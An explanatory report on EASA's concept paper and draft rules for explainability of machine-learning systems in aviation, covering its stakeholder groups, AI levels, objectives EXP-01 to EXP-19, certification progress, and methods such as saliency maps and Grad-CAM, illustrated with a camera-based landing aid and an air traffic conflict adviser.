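# Development and operational explainability in EASA's guidance on aviation AI

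## The two kinds of explanation and who needs each

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for two kinds of explanation when a machine-learning system has a part in aviation safety. Development explainability is for the people who build, approve, maintain or investigate the system, and it explains the model in detail. Operational explainability gives the people who work with the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, usable information about how it reached a result.

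EASA regulates civil aviation safety in the European Union. In its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA expects artificial intelligence to affect all of its core processes: certification, rulemaking, organisation approvals and standardisation. An organisation that wants to put a new aircraft system or air traffic control tool into service has to satisfy EASA or a national authority that the system or tool is safe. EASA calls that organisation the applicant.

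The main text for applicants is the second issue of a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which EASA released in March 2024. Nineteen of its objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-19, concern explainability. They are guidance, not yet law. When EASA released the paper, the aviation news outlet AIN (2024) reported that the agency wants people to stay involved in these developments and oversee them. EASA published draft rules in November 2025 (NPA 2025-07). In June 2026 it opened a ten-week consultation on a Proposed Issue 03, which adds further AI techniques and more autonomous systems. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in September 2026, EASA (2026) still calls that issue "Proposed".

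EASA also concedes in Issue 02 that some of the objectives may assume more than current technology can do, and an applicant with a neural network has to find out which ones.

### Why the code does not explain a neural network

Programmers write conventional avionics software from requirements. A reviewer can trace each requirement to specific lines of code, and trace those lines back to the requirement. If the software suppresses a warning below 500 feet, an engineer can point to the code that does it.

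A neural network has code too, but the code is short and general. Each layer takes a list of numbers *x* and computes σ(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a matrix of weights, *b* a list of offsets and σ a simple non-linear function. The result feeds the next layer. The weights come from training rather than from a programmer. In supervised learning, an algorithm runs labelled examples through the network, uses a cost function to measure the gap between output and label, and adjusts the weights to shrink that gap. The network's behaviour depends on these weights, often millions of them, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. A reviewer who reads every line of the code therefore learns how the program multiplies matrices, but not why it mistook a taxiway for a runway.

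Opaque models are often called "black boxes". In the first issue of its concept paper, from December 2021, EASA wrote that opaqueness makes machine-learning models "look like unverifiable black boxes". In Issue 02, EASA changed this to "more difficult to verify", in contrast to rule-based software. The newer wording is better because it treats opacity as a matter of degree and allows that evidence could still help verify a model.

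Most of that evidence comes from learning assurance, the planned activities by which an applicant shows that a trained model meets its requirements, generalises to new data, and is robust. These claims hold within the operational design domain (ODD), the specified ranges and distributions of input conditions for which the applicant assures the model's performance. The applicant defines the ODD for the AI/ML constituent, which is the part of the system that contains the trained model and the software and hardware directly around it.

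EASA treats learning assurance as a precondition for explainability and calls explainability "impractical" without it. That order makes sense because an account of a model's inner workings gives a certifier very little to rely on if nobody has shown that the model works. But EASA acknowledges that learning assurance may not give enough insight into the inner design of complex models such as neural networks. Development explainability is meant to provide some of that insight. If the model is still partly opaque, EASA expects the applicant to consider an extra layer of protection, such as a conventional backup system.

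The AI level classifies a system by its authority. At Level 1A, the system augments what a person perceives or analyses, and at 1B it helps with a decision. At Level 2A, it carries out actions under the end user's direction, and at 2B it works jointly with the end user and the two can redistribute tasks as they go. At Level 3A, it decides and acts with a human as safeguard, and at 3B it has no end user. The need for operational explanations therefore grows with the level until it disappears at 3B, while development explanations are needed at every level.

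### Two example systems

A camera-based landing aid and an adviser for air traffic controllers will serve as examples.

The landing aid is a real system that the company Daedalean built for small aircraft, and EASA works through it as a case in Issue 02. A camera on the aircraft's nose supplies colour images of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers per image. A convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition, finds the runway in the image. Conventional software crops the image around the runway, and the network computes the runway's geometry from the crop. Conventional software then works out the aircraft's position relative to the runway and filters that position over time. The cockpit display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the chosen glide path, horizontally and vertically, much as a radio-based instrument landing system would.

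The system works for hard-surface runways, by day and in good visibility. Limits on altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather apply to the whole operation. The ODD adds limits on brightness and contrast, which matter to the camera. EASA puts the system at Level 1A because it gives the pilot additional information without suggesting any action. EASA still assumes that the system can contribute to failures up to the severity class "Hazardous", and a link to the autopilot would raise both the severity to consider and the AI level.

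The controller's adviser is a hypothetical system of a familiar kind. It uses radar tracks, flight plans and forecast winds to predict conflicts, in which two aircraft would come closer than the minimum distance, some minutes ahead. It then proposes a solution, such as turning one aircraft ten degrees right or holding the other at a lower level. A neural network trained on recorded and simulated traffic ranks the candidate solutions.

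The AI level of a conflict-resolution adviser depends on who carries out the solution. If the controller decides and gives the instruction, the adviser is Level 1B. EASA gives conflict detection and resolution as an example of Level 2A, where the system can carry out an action under the controller's direction and oversight. The same network could run at either level, but the controller would need to know different things at each.

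### What EASA's definition asks for

EASA defines AI explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with the "appropriate level of detail" and "appropriate timing". An explanation is one instance of that capability, so a single convincing explanation in an applicant's demonstration is not yet evidence that the system can supply good ones across its operational design domain (ODD).

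The definition contains five conditions, and an explanation can meet some without meeting others. To be understandable, an explanation must be something its reader can perceive correctly and make sense of while doing the task at hand. A plot of activations inside the network may be clear to a data scientist but useless to a pilot. To assess relevance for end users, EASA asks whether the receiver can use the explanation to judge if a decision or action is appropriate. "The network has fourteen layers" is clear and may be true, but it isn't relevant to an air traffic controller because it doesn't help with that judgment.

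"Reliable" is the least settled of the five words. It could mean that the explanation is true to what the model computed, which researchers call faithfulness, or that the output itself is dependable. In Issue 01, EASA put both under the heading "Reliability of the information", with one objective on the validity of the explanation and the next on an indication of how reliable the output is. In Issue 02, EASA separates them, with EXP-17 covering the validity of the explanation and EXP-04 the confidence in the output. The separation is useful because a faithful explanation of a wrong output can still lead an investigator to the source of the error. When the explanation is unfaithful but the output is correct, readers learn to trust the system for the wrong reasons, and they can't detect this from the output.

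The level of detail and timing of an explanation depend on who needs it. A safety investigator can spend months on recorded data, while a pilot on final approach has seconds. EASA's overview of its framework includes the timing condition only in its description of operational explainability.

EASA does not quantify any of the five conditions. It says that explainability has to be "operationalised" before anyone can measure or assess it, and for end users it proposes a first set of attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. It adds that the definition may evolve with research. For now, then, an applicant has to agree with the authority on what counts as "appropriate" for each system.

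### Four groups and what they need

EASA names four groups of people whose roles create a need for explanations:

- people who develop AI applications, such as systems and software engineers and data scientists;
- people who approve or certify the systems, at certification authorities and national supervisory authorities;
- people who work with the applications in operation, such as flight crews and air traffic controllers;
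- people who analyse afterwards what an application did, such as maintenance staff and safety investigators.

Four groups, but only two kinds of explanation. EASA's reason is that developers and after-the-event analysts share most of their motives and want a very detailed view of the system's inner function, while end users want explanations that suit the operation. The needs then fall into two columns:

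| Development and post-operation | Operation |
|---|---|
| Develop the trustworthiness of the system | Help to build the end user's trust |
| Establish causal relationships between the model's input and its output | Help the end user to anticipate the system's behaviour |
| Find the model's boundaries and help to fix it | Help the end user to understand actions and decisions |
| Bring out undesirable bias in the data sets and the model | |
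| Let stakeholders identify and explain errors, or weak performance in parts of the input space | |
| Support certification and oversight | |
| Support continuous analysis of the system's behaviour | |
| Support the safety investigation of accidents and incidents | |

The left column mostly lists engineering tasks, each of which an applicant can turn into evidence. To examine causal relationships, for example, an engineer can change one input, hold the rest constant and observe the output, because EASA's guidance covers only models that are frozen at approval. This is laborious with 786,432 inputs, but the experiment is well defined.

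The right column is shorter and harder to test because it concerns what happens in a person's mind. Trust is an awkward item because it is an attitude towards the system, and an explanation can change that attitude without changing the system's trustworthiness. EASA describes explainability as one of several contributors to trust, along with the system's maturity, its predictability and the end user's own experience with it. It also points out that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not raise trust, and it should not. The useful measure of an explanation is whether pilots' trust drops when the system's performance does, rather than how much they come to like the system.

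EASA also wants operational explanations because end users become less aware of the logic behind automatic decisions and actions as systems take over more tasks. This can make the interaction less efficient and prevent trust from forming.

A person's job title does not determine which kind of explanation they need. Maintenance staff are among the people who need development explainability to analyse events afterwards, but EASA also lists the maintenance engineer, alongside the crew member and the controller, as an audience for operational explainability. An engineer who uses a neural network to look for damage in X-ray images of a component is that network's end user, and so needs operational explainability. The same engineer needs development explainability when tracing a fault in a landing aid after a flight. EASA notes that "operational" covers any activity for which people use an AI-based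 system, not only flying.

### How the split came about

EASA first made the distinction in Issue 01, where it separated what people need to know for a model to be "understandable" from what "the user" should learn about how a system reached its results. The two kinds of information differed in what they explained, a model or a result, and in who they were for, although "the user" could be almost anyone. In Issue 02, EASA tightened the wording so that the model has to be "interpretable" and the information about results goes to "the end user".

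Issue 01 listed three groups, and Issue 02 lists four. Issue 01 left out the approvers, although the same chapter named the certification authority among those who require explanations. The consultation draft of Issue 02, which EASA published in February 2023, also left them out. The final text added them, together with the entry on certification and oversight in the table of needs. This small change lets an authority cite its own need for an explanation when it asks an applicant for one.

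The larger change was to separate the two kinds. Issue 01 covered both in a single chapter on AI explainability, which EASA split up in the February 2023 draft. Development explainability moved next to learning assurance, in a block that EASA renamed AI assurance. Operational explainability became the first element of a new block on human factors. EASA attributed this to its work on Level 2 systems, which required human-factors guidance on more than explanations.

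In Issue 01, EASA classed indicating an output's reliability and monitoring inputs and outputs as operational explainability. In Issue 02, it places the corresponding design objectives under development explainability and says that feedback from monitoring may contribute to what end users receive. The applicant can now separate two decisions that Issue 01 combined. Engineers have to build the monitoring capability in any case, while human-factors specialists decide whether a pilot should see the result, and in what form.

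EASA allows an applicant to reuse the methods it chose for development explainability to meet the operational objectives. This can save work, but a picture that helped an engineer debug the network may not be understandable or relevant to a pilot who sees it on a cockpit display.

EASA's grouping also has a weakness, because it sorts people by how deep an explanation they want and not by what they want explained. A certifier mostly wants to know how the model behaves as a whole, which calls for an item-level explanation. An investigator wants to know why the model produced a particular output at a particular moment, which calls for an output-level explanation, and a pilot often needs one too. In that respect the investigator has more in common with the pilot than with the developer, so applicants should not use the grouping to decide what an explanation has to be about.

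### What the certifier and the user ask of each system

EASA sets three minimum goals for development explanations: to strengthen the link between input and output, to detect bias that remains in the model, and to support the absence of unintended behaviour. For the landing aid, all three depend on what the network uses to find a runway. Suppose that many of the training images show a hangar beside the runway threshold. The network could learn to place the corners partly by the hangar, score well on those runways, and misplace the corners on a runway without one. To help detect this, the test data should include runways that were not in the training data. Saliency analysis, which estimates which parts of an image matter most to the output, can also help. EASA describes using it in this case to reveal whether the network relies on markings peculiar to certain runways or on adjacent objects.

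The pilot, by contrast, needs to know whether the guidance on the display is right for this runway now. The prototype display shows a zoomed-in inset of the runway, with the corners marked where the network has placed them. If the corners sit precisely on the runway, the design implies that the guidance is accurate. EASA calls this a "powerful explanation of the quality of the output". The display also shows measures of uncertainty.

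The inset is a clever solution because it shows an intermediate result that a person can check by eye in a second or two, and everything after that result is conventional software. EASA's definition covers how the application produces its results, and the inset explains only the later half of that process. It does not show how the neural network found the corners. That is probably enough for this pilot, but the certifier could not accept it, because a correct picture on one approach is no evidence that the next will be correct.

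The certifier would look for similar faults in the conflict adviser, which is trained on recorded traffic. Those records reflect the habits of the controllers who handled the traffic. If they routinely turned aircraft left in one sector because of a military area that has since closed, the network may keep ranking left turns higher there. The certifier would want to know which inputs drive the ranking of solutions, in which traffic densities and sector layouts the ranking gets worse, and whether the network ever proposes a turn that solves one conflict but creates another.

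The controller would want to know which pair of aircraft the proposal concerns, which other traffic the system considered, and why it favours a turn over a change of level. The controller also needs to know how long the proposal remains usable, since an explanation is no help if the conflict develops before the controller can finish reading it.

The controller has no equivalent of the runway corners. The pilot can compare the inset with the runway ahead, but the controller has to judge a proposal about where several aircraft will be in some minutes' time. By the time anyone can see whether the proposal was good, it is too late to reject it.

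## Which text and which objectives apply to a system

Before preparing explanations, an applicant has to find out which text applies and which of the nineteen objectives it must meet. It could base its plans on any of three EASA texts, none of which is binding on its own: Issue 02, the draft rules in NPA 2025-07, or Proposed Issue 03.

### How the guidance becomes binding

In Issue 02, EASA presents a first set of usable objectives but does not yet consider them "definitive or detailed guidance", and it says the paper does not guarantee final approval. The objectives take effect when EASA brings them into a project through a special condition or a certification review item. A special condition is an extra requirement that EASA sets when its existing specifications do not cover a new technology. A certification review item is a document in which EASA and one applicant settle how to handle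 a difficult point. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA has already used this approach with several manufacturers. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they write from the applicant's side.

One special condition is public, EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), numbered SC-AI-01. It supplements CS-23, the certification specifications for smaller aeroplanes. EASA issued it because an applicant had proposed a neural network and the relevant paragraphs of CS-23 did not adequately cover explainability or ethics. The condition is a few lines long and requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with "each applicable objective" in Chapter C of the concept paper, and to plan the system's development accordingly.

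The condition cites Issue 01 of the concept paper. An applicant who organises its evidence by Issue 02 may find that it doesn't match the condition, because EASA regrouped and reworded the objectives between the two issues. The applicant should therefore get EASA to confirm early, preferably in a review item, which issue the project follows. EASA may already be updating its conditions. A background note to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions updated special conditions for CS-25, the specifications for large aeroplanes, but gives no details.

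### Systems that Issue 02 does not reach

Issue 02 covers machine learning, including deep learning, and leaves other techniques to later issues. EASA says there that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, which reasons from explicit rules or facts. Such a system may be easier to explain than a neural network, but Issue 02 has no objectives for it. Issue 02 also does not cover systems that combine machine learning with knowledge-based AI, a category that EASA says includes large language models.

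EASA also limits how critical a system's AI/ML constituents can be. Aviation engineers assign each item of software or hardware a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. A higher level requires more rigorous development and verification. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept AI/ML constituents only if they contain no items at level A or B and the applicant trained the model offline by supervised learning. They add that an applicant can't claim a lower level just because the model is a small part of a larger system.

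This matters for the landing aid, whose "Hazardous" severity class normally leads to level B. In the roadmap on its website, Daedalean nevertheless aimed for level C when landing guidance only assisted the pilot, and for level B only once the system controlled the aircraft directly. Whether level C is enough depends on the safety assessment, including what else in the cockpit would catch a wrong output. The applicant has to settle this before planning its explanations, because EASA would not yet accept the network at level B, however well the applicant could explain it.

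Manufacturers and maintenance organisations may use AI as a tool that never enters the aircraft or the control room. EASA's September 2026 conference paper proposes a separate test for such tools. A tool may not need qualification if people independently verify everything it produces, but it does if they rely on its output in a safety-related activity without that check. For example, a network might not need qualification if an engineer inspects every X-ray image anyway and uses the network only as a second look.

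### The draft rules

NPA 2025-07 is a notice of proposed amendment, the form in which EASA puts draft rules out for comment. EASA published it on 10 November 2025 as the first step of a rulemaking task numbered RMT.0742. The terms of reference for the task, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 and divide it into four parts:

1. a regulatory framework for trustworthy AI in aviation;
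2. generic means of compliance and guidance to go with it;
3. changes to the existing rules in the aviation domains that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act names;
4. changes to the rules in other domains, such as aerodromes.

The current NPA sets out the generic framework, and a second NPA will connect it to each domain's rules. The landing aid falls under the regulation on initial airworthiness, and the conflict adviser falls under the regulations on air traffic management and ground equipment. Until EASA amends those regulations, applicants in either domain have a draft standard but no obligation to meet it.

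Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* gave 2026 as the date for the second NPA. EASA had not yet issued it as of 10 September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The comment period for the first NPA had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

On its page for the NPA, EASA presents the draft as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Artificial Intelligence Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act applies directly to civil aviation only to a limited extent and relies on aviation's own legislation to incorporate the requirements. An aviation applicant will therefore meet most of the Act through EASA's rules. Mondaq gives 2 August 2028 as the date from which the high-risk duties apply to safety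 components in products under EU sector legislation. This date puts some pressure on EASA's timetable, but applicants still depend on the sector rules being in place.

Only the outline of the NPA's approach to explainability is clear. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it classifies systems by their authority and then adjusts the assurance requirements by safety impact, as it does for conventional systems. The elements Halldale lists include explainability, robustness and human oversight. AVweb describes the draft as covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The NPA probably keeps Issue 02's division of explainability between AI assurance and human factors, because EASA based the task on that issue.

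At least one item may have moved from ethics to explainability. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller from November 2025, shows how EASA was rearranging its ethics objectives. A note on one slide reads "Push interaction with AI to EXP", which seems to refer to telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. If the change survives, an applicant would have to give end users one more piece of information, although a very simple one.

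EASA's most recent summary, published in September 2026, does not mention the split. It has a single theme, "Transparency and explainability", which it describes as the information that users, organisations and authorities need about a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. "Transparency" is the Act's term. But EASA wrote the paper to introduce its approach to authorities in Asia and the Pacific, so the merged heading is weak evidence that the rules will merge the objectives.

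### Proposed Issue 03

The comment period for Proposed Issue 03 closed on 12 August 2026. In its announcement, EASA describes the issue as the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap. The issue adds reinforcement learning (where a model learns by trial and error from rewards), symbolic AI, and Level 3 systems whose end user may be remote or absent. The announcement does not mention any change to the explainability objectives.

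How useful Proposed Issue 03 is to an applicant depends on the system. An applicant with a supervised neural network at Level 1 or 2 has little reason to switch from Issue 02 to a proposal that EASA may still change. Proposed Issue 03 is the better starting point for a conflict adviser that learned its ranking through reinforcement learning in a simulator, even though the controller would see the same screen as with a supervised system.

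The September paper also includes a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information with no direct end-user interaction or link to decisions. Issue 02's scale starts at 1A. If EASA adopts Level 0 in its rules, operational explainability probably would not apply there, since no one works with the output directly.

### Which objectives apply at which level

Under Issue 02, EXP-01 to EXP-09 make up development explainability, including the monitoring and recording that support analysis after an event. EXP-10 to EXP-19 make up operational explainability. The AI level decides whether the second group applies:

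| AI level | EXP-01 to EXP-09 | EXP-10 to EXP-19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Apply | Nothing added |
| 1B, 2A, 2B | Apply | Apply |
| 3A | Apply | Apply, for the human who acts as safeguard |
| 3B | Apply | No end user to explain to |

The two Level 3 rows are only an indication, because Issue 02 sets objectives for Levels 1 and 2.

The AI level makes little difference to development explainability. Criticality matters more, and EASA uses Chapter D of Issue 02 to adjust the objectives to it. This makes sense because how well a certifier needs to understand a model depends on what happens when the model is wrong. A Level 1A landing aid that displays a false glide path could be more dangerous than a Level 2A system that automatically changes a radio frequency.

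Even with "nothing added" at 1A, the end user has some protection. The ordinary human-factors requirements for displays and alerts still apply, and the applicant still has to build the confidence indication and the monitoring because they belong to the first group. The result can be odd, though. EASA praises the landing aid's inset of the runway as an explanation, yet the operational objectives do not require an explanation at 1A.

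### Three cases

The first example is a system that predicts how fast an aircraft will climb or descend, one of EASA's use cases for air traffic management. A conventional predictor calculates the climb from performance data and an assumed weight, because the real weight is often unavailable to the ground system. A neural network can instead learn typical climbs from recorded flights. The output improves the trajectory on the controller's screen but doesn't recommend anything, so the system is Level 1A. The applicant must provide the explanations required for developers, the authority and investigators. If two aircraft come too close because one climbed more slowly than predicted, the investigator needs recorded inputs and outputs to find out why. The applicant doesn't have to explain the climb rate to the controller beyond meeting ordinary display requirements.

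That is reasonable as long as the prediction is used on its own. But trajectory predictions also feed conflict detection. If the network predicts a climb that the aircraft can't achieve, a conflict resolver that uses the prediction may propose the wrong manoeuvre, and the controller will want to know what climb the proposal was based on. The resolver's applicant then needs information from inside the prediction system, whose applicant had no duty to make that system understandable to controllers. The two applicants should agree on access to this information when they define the boundary between their systems.

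The second case is a system that recommends a diversion airport when the destination closes or a passenger falls ill. Its network bases the recommendation on fuel, weather, runway length and medical facilities, and the crew decides. This is a Level 1B system, so both groups of objectives apply. There is commercial interest in such systems. AVweb reports that one finalist in an EASA competition in September 2026 helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, and that its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, wants crews to be able to trace the system's reasoning.

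A small design change could move the diversion adviser to Level 1A. If it only listed the airports within range and the weather at each, leaving the comparison to the crew, it would support analysis without recommending anything, and the ten operational objectives would no longer apply. But if the network sorts the list from best to worst, a tired crew will probably treat the top airport as a recommendation, whatever the manual calls it. An applicant has an incentive to describe such a list as information, so the authority should observe how crews use it in the simulator and classify a ranking they follow as decision support.

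The third case is the conflict adviser at Level 2A, where it carries out the solution itself. The same nineteen objectives are relevant as at 1B, but the applicant can't simply reuse the 1B evidence, because the controller now needs the explanation not only to choose a solution but also to decide whether to stop something the system is already doing. EASA adds objectives on human-AI teaming at this level, which affect the same display. The criticality may also rise, because a wrong output can reach the aircraft without the controller acting on it, and that would make the requirements on the development side stricter too.

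### What has reached certification

The first approvals are taking longer than EASA and the industry expected. Daedalean applied in December 2021 for approval of a camera-based system that detects other air traffic. EASA issued a certification review item for it in April 2022, and the company hoped for certification in 2023. In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024), EASA's AI programme manager said the framework would allow a first Level 1 certification in 2025. By October 2025, according to AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, the traffic detector had passed two of four audits, and no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. CAPA's note gives early 2026 as a possible certification date, but the system does not seem to have been certified so far.

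The first AI system that EASA certified was probably a runway-overrun warning system. In December 2025, Brazil's civil aviation authority, ANAC, announced a special condition for an Embraer system that warns pilots when the aircraft may not be able to stop on the remaining runway. The system uses frozen multi-layer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, and ANAC classes it as Level 1 because it gives warnings without acting on the controls. In July 2026, Air Data News' *EASA approves runway overrun warning system for Embraer E2 jets* reported that EASA had certified Embraer's overrun warning system for the E2 family. The article mentions only "algorithms", so that EASA approved the same neural networks is an inference. The inference is plausible because Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* had named overrun warnings as a likely first application, ahead of traffic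 detection.

Neither announcement lists the explanations that Embraer had to supply. They would depend largely on whether the system is Level 1A or 1B on EASA's scale, but ANAC gives only "Level 1". An alert that the runway is too short is information, while an instruction to go around would be closer to a recommendation.

In a more detailed example from the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the company's initial white paper, which covered the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results against its requirements. Explainability was not a separate item. The function was at assurance level D, two levels below the limit at which EASA stops accepting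 AI, and the pilot always made the decision. On EASA's scale, recommending an altitude would be Level 1B, and the applicant would also have to give the pilot an explanation.

Collins used the compact network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Embraer may have done something similar, as ANAC stresses that its networks need little memory and processing. When a network approximates a known calculation, engineers can run both on the same inputs and see exactly where they differ. The calculation also gives them an independent account of what the answer should be and why. No such calculation exists for finding a runway or a glider in a camera image, so a certifier can learn little from these early projects about how to judge explanations of a vision network.

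## Explaining a model to developers, certifiers and investigators

An applicant has to decide who needs explanations of a neural network, and what for, before running any explanation method on it. The first three explainability objectives in EASA's *Concept Paper* follow that order. The applicant lists the stakeholders under EXP-01, identifies what each one needs under EXP-02, and chooses methods that meet those needs under EXP-03. An engineer with free software can overlay a coloured map on a runway image in an afternoon, but the map is evidence only if someone has specified beforehand what it should show.

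The training schedule is another reason to follow this order. Under a separate objective, LM-02, the applicant has to write requirements for the training process, and these include the explainability capabilities of the selected model. An applicant that leaves EXP-02 until the network is finished may find that the type of network it chose can't supply what the certifier needs.

### Listing the stakeholders and their needs

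EXP-01 covers all stakeholders except end users, whom the applicant lists under another objective. For each stakeholder, the applicant states the role, responsibilities and expected expertise, including any assumptions about training and skills.

The aviation and transport industry had worked on the same question before Issue 02. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) distinguish three profiles in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from the French-Canadian research programme DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning). Regular users need explanations that are easy to interpret, with few details. Model developers need precise information on how the output depends on the input, so completeness matters most to them. External entities, such as certification authorities, check that the model has the required properties and may also ask the applicant to demonstrate that regular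 users get adequate explanations.

Delseny and colleagues divide an explanation's completeness into precision and scope. Precision is how much detail a person needs to reach the right conclusion. Predicting where a ball will land, for example, doesn't require general relativity. Scope is the set of conditions under which the explanation holds. Applicants could easily forget to consider it. For example, the explanation "The network relies on the runway edges" may be true at one kilometre but false at five, where the edges are only a few pixels apart and the surroundings provide more information.

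EASA's list of needs closely matches the white paper's. This is no surprise, since Guillaume Soudain, who wrote Issue 02, also reviewed the white paper. But the three profiles leave out the safety investigator, whom *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) includes. EASA and Daedalean carried out this study between July 2020 and May 2021, using a camera-based traffic detector as their example. The study describes an explanation by what it explains, who receives it, and the time and expertise the recipient needs to understand it.

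For the landing aid, an applicant's list could look like this:

| Stakeholder | Responsibility | Assumed expertise | Need | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer | Trains and corrects the network | Knows the network and can run any method | Find which image features move the runway corners, and why errors cluster on some runways | Item and output level |
| Safety engineer | Includes the network's errors in the safety assessment | Statistics and avionics, little machine learning | Know which conditions could cause large errors on many approaches at once | Item level |
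| Certification expert | Judges the applicant's evidence | Machine-learning assurance, but no part in the training | Check that the network uses features common to all runways in the ODD | Item level, with sampled outputs |
| Engineer supporting the fleet | Analyses deviations in service | Avionics, plus training on the analysis tools | Tell a systematic fault from an isolated one | Output level |
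| Safety investigator | Reconstructs an accident or incident | Accident analysis, with outside help on machine learning | Establish why the network misplaced the corners on one approach | Output level |

The last row affects the design of the aircraft system, because an investigator can apply an output-level method only if the system has saved the camera image as well as the output.

Under objective EXP-02, the applicant should then characterise each need for explainability. EASA's anticipated means of compliance for this objective set three minimum goals for development explanations, which concern the link between input and output, residual bias, and unintended behaviours.

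For the landing aid, a stronger input-output link means the engineer can identify which parts of the image determine the position of the corners, and how far the corners move when one of those parts changes. Residual bias is bias that remains after the applicant has checked the data, such as a dependence on hangars beside the threshold. EASA expects explanations to help detect it in the trained model, the inference model or both. The inference model is the version that engineers have converted to run on the aircraft's hardware, and a map made before the conversion may not be accurate for it.

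The absence of unintended behaviours is much harder to support. An explanation method can reveal an unintended behaviour, such as a hangar shifting the corners. If it reveals nothing, the network may be sound, or the engineers may have picked the wrong images. Explanations can contribute evidence, but testing and the rest of learning assurance are also needed.

### Methods that explain the model as a whole

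For EXP-03, EASA refers applicants to the methods in CoDANN II. It calls these methods illustrative because they apply mainly to convolutional networks for images. Such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a map of numbers, called activations, that are high where the image matches the filter's pattern. Later layers apply further filters to those maps.

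The simplest item-level method is to display the filters as pictures. A first-layer filter has a depth of three, one for each colour channel, so an engineer can view it as a small colour image. Cima and colleagues did this with 32 filters of 7 by 7 pixels from an aircraft-detection network and compared them with the filters of an untrained copy. Noisy filters can indicate too little training, but smooth ones do not prove that the training succeeded. The method does not work for deeper layers. One layer of AlexNet, a well-known image network, has 384 filters, each 3 by 3 with a depth of 256, and nobody can picture how they combine.

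A more informative method is to search for maximally activating inputs. The engineer chooses a quantity *g* in the network, such as one activation or the score for "runway", runs a data set *D* through the network, and keeps the images with the highest values:

*x*₀ = argmax *g*(*x*), for *x* in *D*

If the images with the highest runway scores all show a hangar, the engineer has reason to suspect bias. But the method can't reveal a pattern that is missing from the data set. Cima and colleagues also note that ordinary testing should have found any errors the method uncovers.

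Generative methods remove the restriction to existing images. The engineer starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases *g*, much as training changes the weights:

*x*₀ = argmax [*g*(*x*) − *R*(*x*)], for any possible image *x*

The term *R*(*x*) penalises unnatural images, such as those with extreme pixel values. Without it, the search tends to produce patterns that strongly activate the network but mean nothing to a person. If an image that maximises the helicopter score contains a manufacturer's logo, that would suggest the network has learned to associate the logo with helicopters.

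The generated images can be misleading. When Cima and colleagues generated an image to maximise the "background" score inside one box, it contained a small object resembling a helicopter, because neighbouring boxes had influenced the search. The optimisation also has many solutions, which vary with the settings, and researchers tend to publish the most readable images. An applicant should therefore fix the settings and the number of images in advance and show the certifier all of them.

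### Methods that explain one output

The most direct output-level method is occlusion. An engineer covers a small square of the image, runs the network again, records how much the output changes, and repeats this across the image. This produces a saliency map, in which brightness shows how much each region matters. With a 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time, a 512 by 512 image takes 961 runs, which is practical on the ground for a few thousand images. However, a grey square on a runway is itself an unusual input, so part of the change may be due to the square rather than to the loss of what it covers.

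Gradient saliency is much cheaper. Near a given image *x*₀, the engineer approximates the network by a linear function:

*g*(*x*) ≈ *g*(*x*₀) + *w*ᵀ(*x* − *x*₀), where *w* = ∂*g*/∂*x* at *x*₀

The number *w*ᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when pixel value *i* changes slightly. One forward run and one backward run give all 786,432 numbers. For the landing aid, *g* could be the horizontal position of one corner, and large values of *w*ᵢ would mark the pixels to which that position is most sensitive.

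A gradient map can understate how much a feature contributes to the output, because it measures only sensitivity to small changes. Once the network has detected the threshold markings with high confidence, brightening them slightly may change nothing. The gradient there is then near zero, even though removing the markings would move the predicted corner by many pixels. An engineer who suspects this can compare the gradient map with an occlusion map of the same image.

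Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, uses the activations of a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. If *A*ᵏ is the *k*-th map in that layer and *Z* the number of cells in it, the method first averages the gradient over the map and then adds up the weighted maps:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σⱼ ∂*g*/∂*A*ᵏⱼ  and  map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The method takes about as much computation as gradient saliency, and its maps are smoother because the layer is coarse. If the layer has 16 by 16 cells, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the landing aid's image. The map may show that the network uses a building well away from the runway, but it can't separate the runway's edge from its markings.

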